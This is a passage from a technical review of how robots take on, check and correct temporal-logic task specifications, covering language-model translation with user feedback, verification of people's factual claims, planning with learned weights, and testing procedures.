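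Kim and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such change is NP-complete. The problem resembles finding the shortest path through a graph, which is easy, except that each deletion counts only once, however many times the robot benefits from it. The best way to continue therefore depends on what the robot has already deleted. In one of their examples, one route to a halfway point deletes requirements 1 and 2, and another deletes 1 and 3. The rest of the way requires deleting 3 and 4. The routes look equally good at the halfway point, but the first needs four deletions in total and the second needs three.

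Their fast algorithm adapts Dijkstra's shortest-path method and stores only one smallest set of deletions for each point in the graph. In this example it keeps the first route and returns four deletions. It can make arbitrarily more deletions than necessary. For any $m$ above 2, they constructed a graph in which three deletions are enough but the algorithm makes $m+1$.

The algorithm did much better on random problems. Kim and colleagues ran 200 tests at each of six sizes, and whenever an exhaustive search finished within eight hours, the algorithm's answer was at most a third larger than the best one. At the largest size, 529 nodes, the algorithm took 1.9 seconds on average, while the exhaustive search finished only 137 of the 200 tests and averaged 36 minutes on those. On realistic missions, the algorithm can still be too slow to use during a task. It took more than 15 minutes on a mission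 with 36,824 states, in which a robot repeatedly gathers and uploads data.

The smallest change in this sense may still seem large to the person. In another of their examples, a robot can move only one of two objects at a time. One rule requires object 2 to be in location 3 after object 1 is there, and another keeps object 1 out of location 3 until object 2 is there. The rules are consistent because both objects could arrive at the same moment, but this robot cannot move them together. The algorithm deletes only the requirement that object 1 reach location 3, so the robot leaves object 1 where it is and half the task is not done.

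If someone asks the cup robot to stay a metre away and the corridor allows only 0.7 m, the smallest revision that makes the task possible may be to delete the rule they just added. Counting deletions treats a safety rule and a minor convenience as equally important. Kim and Fainekos later gave each proposition a preference level and minimised either the sum of the levels deleted or the highest one. Minimising the highest level protects an important rule even if the robot has to give up several minor ones. Someone still has to set the levels, or choose among the possible revisions when the conflict arises.

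### Checking a translation before the robot moves

Roy and Huang assumed correct translation, but mistakes at this stage are dangerous because every later step can work perfectly and the planner will still, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out, optimise for the wrong task.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) lets the user correct the translation without seeing any logic. A language model turns the request into an STL formula, and the system translates that formula back into English. The user accepts the English version or explains what is wrong with it, and the model tries again, for up to ten rounds. The English must come from the formula rather than from a guess at what the user meant, because otherwise the user would miss errors in the formula.

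In one run, the user asked for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula was $\mathbf F_{[0,300]}\textit{closed}$, which the system translated as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replied that the blind had to stay closed throughout, and the second formula, $\mathbf G_{[0,300]}\textit{closed}$, was correct.

Ye and Yin tested seven language models on 500 requirements written by experts. These are four of the results:

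| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |

The content of the corrections mattered. When the simulated user said only that the model was wrong and should try again, Qwen2.5-7B reached 50% instead of 76%, and Qwen3.8-Max reached 89.9% instead of 99.5%.

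Another language model played the user in these tests, so the third column shows what that model accepted. Its judgement seems good, because experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. In a separate study, real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, and in at least 92.5% of sessions with each of the four strongest models. Acceptance shows that users were satisfied with the English version, but not that the formula matched what they wanted.

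Rewriting formulas as indented English did not help people in the capture-the-flag study, which gives some reason for doubt. But those participants had to work out whether every permitted plan would win, which is much harder than comparing a sentence with one's own request.

The loop can also get stuck. One request had four parts: a robot should stay still in a room from 7:00 to 7:15, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes of the pickup, and keep below 2 m/s throughout. Counting seconds from 7:00, the correct formula was

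$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf G_{[0,900]}(\textit{in room}\wedge \textit{speed}=0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf F_{[900,1200]}\,\textit{pickup}\\
&\wedge\ \mathbf G_{[900,1200]}(\textit{pickup}\rightarrow\mathbf F_{[0,120]}\,\textit{delivered})\ \wedge\ \mathbf G_{[0,1320]}(\textit{speed}<2).
\end{aligned}$$

Qwen2.5-3B first proposed that the robot be still at some point in the first 15 seconds. By round 4 it had corrected this to staying still in the room for 900 seconds, but the other three parts were missing. It then returned the same formula every time until round 10, although the user restated the missing parts after each attempt. The English version had shown the error and the user had explained it, but the model was too weak to use the explanation. A program could limit such failures by having the model translate one clause at a time and joining the accepted clauses itself. This would also stop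 a later correction from damaging a clause the user had already approved.

*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check for LTL instructions. Its system, LIMP, asks the user two questions before the robot moves. For "bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", LIMP first asks whether the toy and the whiteboard are the right objects. It then lists the subgoals in order, starting with being near the toy before picking it up, and asks whether they are right. LIMP uses fixed rules to produce these sentences from the formula's automaton. If the user objects, a language model uses the correction to write a new formula. Quartey and colleagues found that a few such exchanges improved the success rate of the plans. Even without them, LIMP planned successfully for 79% of instructions with complicated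 constraints on space and time, compared with 38% for each of two planners based on language models.

A sentence can sound right when the formula behind it is too weak. In another of their examples, the user adds that the robot should watch out for a second robot in front of the toy. The formula has the form

$$\mathbf F(A\wedge\mathbf F(B\wedge\mathbf F(C\wedge\neg D\wedge\mathbf FE))),$$

where $C$ means being near the whiteboard and $D$ means being near the second robot. Taken literally, it forbids being near the second robot only at the moment when the first one reaches the whiteboard, so a close pass on the way there is allowed. LIMP's planner may still avoid the second robot, because it turns the conditions on each subgoal into areas to steer clear of. But a user who reads "near the whiteboard and not near the robot" is unlikely to notice the gap. Showing a trajectory that the formula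 permits, such as one with a close pass, would make it much easier to see.

*VeriPlan* (2025) also checks the plan before execution. The user ticks the correct version of each constraint, a language model translates it into LTL, and a model checker tests the plan against it.

### Corrections to a robot that is already moving

During execution, the robot has to do something while the conversation goes on. Stopping is often safe, but not if the robot is blocking a doorway or holding a pan over a flame. The system also has to check the new formula against the robot's current position and remaining time. LIMP would need further changes because it assumes that the surroundings don't change after it maps them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a later dissertation, addresses part of this problem with REALM, which updates the robot's model of the scene after each manipulation so that the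 next instruction refers to the scene's current state.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) comes close to the full sequence. A language model translates an operator's command into STL, and a reachability calculation finds any parts of the formula that the vehicle cannot satisfy. If there are none, a planner produces a trajectory. Otherwise the system rejects the formula, and the language model uses the impossible parts and the map to explain the problem and ask the operator to change the command. The operator therefore decides what to give up, whereas in minimal revision a count determines this. A mid-task version would have to run the calculation from the vehicle's current state and combine the new command with what remains of the old one.

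Other recent systems revise plans during or after failures, but without a person's correction. *STeP* (2026) translates an instruction into STL, monitors the formula while the robot works and reuses it to plan a new attempt after a failure, such as a drawer that did not close. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) checks a language model's task plan for contradictions with STL specifications before computing any motion, and revises the plan based on a diagnosis of later failures. Both change the plan to fit a fixed specification, whereas a spoken correction often requires changing the specification instead.

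Robots can respond to speech immediately if they don't use a formula. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to choose short verbal instructions, such as "pick up the bag", and another to carry them out. When a person speaks, their words temporarily replace the first policy's instruction. On tasks such as packing a bag and making trail mix, live corrections raised success from 15% to 50%, and training the first policy on the recorded corrections raised it from 15% to 45% without further corrections. This works well for brief adjustments such as "move a bit to the left". But a rule for the rest of the task, such as "never hold the bag upside down", must persist in a form that the robot can check its plans against, which a formula provides.

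### When the person may be wrong

All these methods treat the person's words as correct once the robot has understood them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, study what a robot should do when someone makes a factual claim that may be false, such as "the saltshaker is in cabinet 2". Their program, GAVA, can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker. If $\pi$ is the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses from deciding immediately are

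$$\text{accept: }(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false accept}},\qquad \text{reject: }\pi\,C_{\text{false reject}}.$$

GAVA compares the expected losses of accepting and rejecting the person's claim with the losses assigned to looking and asking, and picks the option with the lowest loss. In the saltshaker example, $\pi$ is 0.5 and either mistake has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot looks. It opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. GAVA treats absence as evidence only when it has a complete list of what is in the place the person named, because not having seen the saltshaker elsewhere doesn't show whether it is in the cabinet.

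Cheng and colleagues tested this in a text-only household simulation. They interrupted 162 tasks near the start with one true and one false claim about an object's location, each in three wordings, which gave 972 corrections. The robot was right every time when it could inspect every location. The setup nearly guarantees this, since the simulation returns complete and accurate lists, and a robot that always looked did equally well.

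The more informative tests measure how much checking the robot can avoid. Each action carried a penalty of 1, a question usually 1.75 and a mistake 6. If the robot can check a claim in one action, it should accept the claim without checking when the probability that it is true exceeds 5/6, because the expected penalty for a mistake is then below 1. To estimate this probability, Cheng and colleagues counted where objects had been in training games. By these counts, the true location was the more likely of the two in 71 of 85 pairs from one set of tasks and 69 of 77 from another.

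In the second set, used to replicate the first result, these estimates lowered the average total cost by 0.52 compared with treating every claim as equally likely to be true or false. The robot made four mistakes in 308 runs, against 32 for a version that relied on the estimates and never looked or asked. Its cost advantage over a version that could ask but not look was 0.21 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.63), so it is unclear whether looking adds much once the robot can ask sensible questions.

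Every method completed every task, so a wrong decision only delayed the robot. The speakers were simulated too, and the researchers chose the penalties. The results therefore support checking selectively, but they give little idea of how often real people's corrections are wrong or how people would react to a robot that checks them.

GAVA also does not change specifications, since a claim about a saltshaker only changes where the robot searches. It could still help with corrections that combine a rule and a fact, such as "don't go through the kitchen, the floor is wet", because the robot can check whether the floor is wet. The robot cannot check a plain preference, such as "stay further away from me", and has no better authority on it than the speaker.

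The same comparison of losses suggests treating corrections that tighten a rule differently from those that loosen one. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the floor is wet, and the loss is 1 for an unnecessary detour and 20 for a fall. Accepting the correction has an expected loss of $0.9\times1=0.9$ and rejecting it $0.1\times20=2$, so the robot should take the detour even though the claim is probably false. Now suppose someone says "you can speed up, there's nobody in the corridor", and this is 90% likely to be true. If the loss is 20 for a collision and 1 for driving slowly for no reason, accepting has an expected loss of $0.1\times20=2$ and rejecting $0.9\times1=0.9$. The robot should keep driving slowly, or look along the corridor first if the loss from looking is less than 0.9.

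## Testing a learned specification and using it for control

A learned formula and its weights only rank trajectories. To control the robot, a planner must search the trajectories the robot could follow for one that scores well, and that trajectory may be unlike any the person judged.

### From learned weights to a trajectory

During learning, the trajectories are known and the weights are not. During planning it is the other way round. With the weights fixed at $w^*$, the planner solves

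$$\max_{x,u}\ r(s,\varphi_{w^*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\ \text{at every step},$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state, $u_t$ is the command it receives, $f$ is a model of how it moves, and $s$ is the resulting trajectory.

Suppose the cup robot has to pass between the person and the shelf, which are $g$ metres apart. If it passes $d$ metres from the person, its margins are $d-0.5$ and $g-d-0.2$. The best position makes the two weighted margins equal, because moving either way would lower one of them. The robot therefore divides the spare room, $g-0.7$, like this:

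$$\text{person margin}=\frac{w_s}{w_p+w_s}(g-0.7),\qquad \text{shelf margin}=\frac{w_p}{w_p+w_s}(g-0.7).$$

In a 1.9 m gap between a person and a shelf, equal weights put the robot 1.1 m from the person and 0.8 m from the shelf. With $w_p=1$ and $w_s=5$, it passes 1.5 m from the person and 0.4 m from the shelf, which suits someone who dislikes having robots nearby.

The planner must use the same definition of weighted robustness as the learner. Under the first definition by Mehdipour and colleagues, a large weight makes a satisfied clause more important instead of less. With the same weights, 1 and 5, a planner built on that definition would prioritize the shelf and pass only 0.7 m from the person. Both planners obey the rules, so a safety check would not reveal the mismatch.

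If the robot's model and the predicates are linear, a mixed-integer linear program can do the planning. "And" is easy to encode, because the score only has to stay below every weighted margin. "Or" needs yes-or-no variables to choose between alternatives. Even "stay 0.5 m from the person" contains an "or", because a linear program has to replace the circle around the person with a polygon. If the polygon is a square, the robot must be to the left, to the right, in front or behind it at every step.

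This kind of planner finds a satisfying trajectory whenever the model allows one, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables* (Kurtz and Lin, 2022) reduces the number needed for an "or" to roughly the logarithm of the number of alternatives, and uses none for "and". *STL and wSTL control synthesis* (Cardona, Kamale and Vasile, 2025) also adds them only for "or"-like operators, and its method handles weighted formulas too. Gradient methods, which Mehdipour and colleagues used, can handle larger problems but may miss a plan that exists.

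The polygon also changes the scores. A square whose sides are 0.5 m from the person has corners 0.71 m away. For a robot at a corner, the planner computes a margin of zero, but the distance the learner used gives a margin of 0.21 m. The plan is still safe, but another plan may score higher under the learned weights.

### A driving controller that also imitates

Karagulle's group built a controller of this kind for driving in 2024 and called it 4C. It learns weights from comparisons, as in their earlier driving study, and also uses a recorded drive $\bar x$ by the same person. It solves

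$$\min_{x,u}\ J(x,\bar x)-\lambda\, r(s,\varphi_{w^*})\quad\text{subject to the car's dynamics and}\quad r(s,\varphi_{w^*})>0,$$

where $J$ measures how far the plan departs from the recorded drive and $\lambda$ sets how much the learned preferences count.

The recording is included because the formula leaves much of the car's behaviour unspecified. The rules for a pedestrian crossing covered the distance to the pedestrian, the destination, acceleration and jerk, but not how a car normally moves within its lane. When the researchers left out the recording in simulation, the cars slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from the pedestrian as possible. This raised the score but looked unlike ordinary driving. Because the score is a minimum, it depends only on the moment with the smallest margin, and it gives the planner no basis for choosing among plans that differ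 only at other moments.

Four people tried 4C in a driving simulator. Three preferred its trajectory to an alternative made with a different $\lambda$, which they found unnatural. The published description doesn't make clear whether the alternative also used the recording. But three of the four liked their own recorded drive better than 4C's version, because it seemed smoother. The researchers suspect that the simulated car moved jerkily because it could not follow the plan exactly. They designed the pilot to gather observations for later work. It can't show whether the learned weights helped, because no one compared a plan made with their own weights to one made with someone else's.

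4C plans the whole trajectory at once and leaves a simpler controller to follow it. Karagulle and colleagues suggest also using learned formulas in a model predictive controller, which plans some way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. This lets it respond to unexpected events, but it needs a record of what the robot has already done. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) gives its controller the trajectory so far because the current state alone can't determine whether the robot will satisfy the formula.

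### Which guarantees survive

Positive weights never change the sign of the score, so any plan with $r>0$ satisfies the formula, even if the learner got the person's preferences wrong or the solver ran out of time before finding the best plan. This guarantee covers only the planned trajectory, and the real robot's motion may still violate the formula for several reasons.

**The model may be inaccurate.** One of 4C's linear models describes a car travelling at about 0.5 m/s, so turning by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians) moves the modelled car sideways by $0.05\,\theta$ metres every tenth of a second. At 10 m/s, a real car would move about $1.0\,\theta$ metres, or 20 times as far. The model can therefore be adequate for a car creeping up to a crossing but useless for one that drives through.

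**The planner checks only certain moments.** A robot that moves at 1 m/s and checks its distance from a stationary person every half second can come up to 25 cm closer between two checks than it was at either one.

**The predicates may not match reality.** The planner needs estimates of where the person is and will be. If the distance estimate is wrong or the person steps forward unexpectedly, the actual trajectory may violate the formula even though the plan satisfies it.

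Learned weights can make these errors more dangerous, because they preserve the sign of the safety margin but not its size. Suppose the gap between the person and the shelf is only 0.82 m, which leaves 12 cm to spare. With equal weights, the robot keeps a margin of 6 cm on each side. With weights of 1 and 5, it leaves 10 cm on the person's side and 2 cm on the shelf's, so a position error of 3 cm could break the shelf rule. The remedy is to require a minimum *unweighted* robustness, large enough to cover the expected errors, and use the weights only to choose among plans that meet it. Requiring 3 cm here would give margins of 9 cm and 3 cm.

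There may also be no plan that satisfies the specification. If the gap is 0.6 m, the two rules together require 10 cm more space than is available. A planner that requires $r>0$ then returns no plan, but many solvers can identify a small set of conflicting constraints.

If the requirement is dropped, weights learned from rule-abiding trajectories are unsuitable for choosing the least bad violation, because a large weight makes a clause matter less when it is satisfied but more when it is violated. With weights of 1 and 5, the planner would break the person rule by 8.3 cm and the shelf rule by only 1.7 cm, even though this is the person who wanted *more* distance. Someone has to say separately which violations they mind least. Andersson and Dimarogonas collect this kind of feedback for tasks that seem infeasible and use it to build the controller that violates the task least.

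### Why fitting the recorded answers is not enough

The planner's guarantee concerns rules and gives no assurance about preferences. Suppose a person ranks the three recorded cup trajectories A, D, B. Any shelf-to-person ratio above 5 reproduces this ranking, so ratios of 6 and 50 both fit every answer. In the 1.9 m gap they give different plans:

| Ratio | Distance from person | Distance from shelf | Shelf margin |
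|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.53 m | 0.37 m | 17 cm |
| 50 | 1.68 m | 0.22 m | 2 cm |

None of the recorded trajectories passed closer than 0.3 m to the shelf, so the person never had a chance to object to a distance of 0.22 m. More comparisons among the same three trajectories would not help. The optimiser pushes whatever the weights reward to an extreme, and the recorded trajectories may not include an example of that extreme.

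The same thing happened in the 4C simulations. In one recorded drive, the car stopped for the pedestrian. In a drive planned with one set of learned weights, it instead went through the crossing before the pedestrian arrived. Both drives satisfied the formula, but a passenger who had chosen between gentle and abrupt stops might be surprised if the car did not stop.

### Could the person check the formula instead?

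If people could read a learned formula and foresee its consequences, they could catch such problems before the robot moved. The two capture-the-flag experiments tested roughly this skill by asking participants whether *every* trajectory a specification allowed would win.

In the first, Siu and colleagues gave each participant 30 specifications. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 people who claimed it were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants who approved faulty specifications may have stopped after finding one winning plan.

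Hurley and colleagues tried to break this habit by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten pairs of specification and map, with the logical operators written as words. A control group just answered "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups first had to draw trajectories that the specification allowed, either three winning ones to answer "valid" or one losing one to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each drawing against the specification.

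| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the groups were small, so drawing could still help. The 95% range for the benefit of drawing with checks, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about −6 to +16 points. Even a 16-point benefit would leave people wrong on about one specification in five, after spending twice as much time.

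The rise in overall accuracy from 45% in the first study to 65% in the second is not clear evidence of progress, because guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. If people either know an answer or guess evenly, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first study and 30% in the second. The specifications and instructions also differed between the studies.

The drawings help explain the errors. Without checks, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was faulty, wrong answers came with correctly drawn trajectories more often than right answers did. People had understood the constraints well enough to draw a permitted winning path, but then concluded that all permitted paths would win. One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to lose.

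Neither study used learned formulas, and the participants were not judging a task they knew well. Learned weights would add to the difficulty, because a reader also has to know when a large weight means that a clause matters less. So there is little evidence that readability lets people catch errors, at least when this requires foreseeing everything a formula permits. People seem to do better when they judge one execution at a time. In an earlier LTL study that Siu and colleagues reanalysed, participants were more accurate at judging whether a single trace satisfied a formula, although they had relevant training and only two possible answers.

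Computers are good at searching for a permitted trajectory that goes wrong, which people found hard. Hurley and colleagues propose generating varied trajectories that barely satisfy the formula and showing them to people as edge cases.

### A test procedure

The proposed procedure below combines this idea with ordinary tests on new data. It uses the same person throughout because a preference is right or wrong only relative to the person who holds it.

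Software should first check that the rules are consistent. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking the consistency of a set of STL requirements as an important open problem, but a planner that finds one trajectory satisfying all the rules has shown that they are consistent for that robot and room. For each clause, the planner should also look for a trajectory that violates it. If none exists, the clause rules nothing out in that setting, and tests there can't show whether it is right.

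**Held-out comparisons.** The person compares pairs of trajectories that were not used in the fitting. The most useful pairs are ones where the learned weights disagree with a simple alternative, such as equal weights or weights fitted to everyone's answers. If the person sides with the learned weights on at least nine of ten such pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, because random choices would produce that result only about 1% of the time. A high score, such as the 79% agreement in the earlier driving study, is hard to interpret without an alternative to compare it with. Repeating a few questions shows how consistent the person is, which limits how high any score can go.

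**Newly planned trajectories.** The planner produces its best trajectory under the learned weights and another under equal weights. The person compares them with a recorded trajectory they liked, without knowing which is which, and can reject all three. The same low-level controller should replay all three, and the tester should measure how closely the robot follows each. The 4C pilot used one controller for everything, but the recordings came from the simulated car itself, so the car could reproduce them smoothly. A person may therefore reject a good plan only because the robot can't follow it as well as a recording. If the person's answers are then used in a new fit, the next test needs new trajectories.

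**Executions close to violation.** For each clause, the planner generates one trajectory that barely satisfies it and one that barely violates it, while both satisfy every other clause by a comfortable margin. The person labels each trajectory acceptable or unacceptable. For the cup robot's 0.5 m rule, distances of 0.6 m and 0.4 m are a reasonable start, because people may not notice smaller differences. If the person rejects the 0.6 m trajectory, the threshold is too low or a rule is missing, and if they accept the 0.4 m one, the threshold may be too high.

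The planner can also search for missing rules by pushing a quantity that the formula does not mention to the robot's limit. In the cup example, it could move at full speed or tilt the cup while staying 0.6 m from the person. A simulation is enough for these tests and is safer than running them on the robot. Random tests are a poor substitute because, although they can bound how often a formula is wrong, they rarely produce the unusual trajectories that an optimiser finds.

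**A changed environment.** The tester keeps the formula and weights fixed, then moves the shelf, narrows the gap, adds a second person or blocks the desk. This can expose a rule that the first room made unnecessary, like the rule about fetching a key in a building where the door was always locked. It also shows what happens when no plan exists. Some controllers learn from examples instead of planning afresh. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis* trains one to handle new but similar layouts, so it needn't be rebuilt whenever an obstacle moves. If such a controller fails, the tester should solve the new layout with an exact planner. The fault is probably in the controller if that plan is good, and in the specification if it is bad.

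### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The person contradicts earlier answers | Lapses of attention; trajectories too alike; a change of mind or context | Repeat questions with the sides swapped; drop near-identical pairs; assume less reliable answers |
| Answers are consistent, but no weights fit them | The formula can't represent the ranking, or omits something the person cares about | Look for a preferred trajectory that is worse on every margin. If there is one, add a clause; if not, try rewriting the formula |
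| The probabilities of the candidate weights never settle | The remaining candidates rank the available pairs alike; the scores are scaled too low; no candidate fits well | Compare the candidates' plans. If these are alike, stop asking; if not, generate new trajectories or draw new candidates |
| The probabilities settle quickly, but validation is poor | The learner trusts each answer too much | Assume less reliable answers and ask more questions |
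| Training fit is good, but validation is poor | Too many weights or copied clauses for the number of answers | Share weights between time steps; remove copies; collect answers on new trajectories |
| Validation is good, but the person dislikes new plans | The optimiser exploits something the formula omits; several weightings fit but plan differently; the controller follows plans badly | Measure how closely the robot follows its plans; ask about planned trajectories; add any missing clause or cost |
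| The person keeps making the same correction | The learner changes weights when a threshold or clause is wrong; the update moves a weight in the wrong direction | Check that the corrected trajectory now scores higher; ask for labels while changing one condition at a time |
| The planner finds no plan | Rules conflict in this environment; a new rule also covers motion before it was given | Start new rules from the present moment; show the person the conflict and ask what may give way |
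| The plan obeys the rules, but the robot breaks them | Model error, sensor error or too long a time step | Require a minimum unweighted margin; improve the model; check more often |
| The robot is needlessly cautious, and nobody corrects it | A threshold is too strict, or a rule applies too widely | Show recordings or simulations of behaviour that the formula forbids and ask whether it is acceptable |
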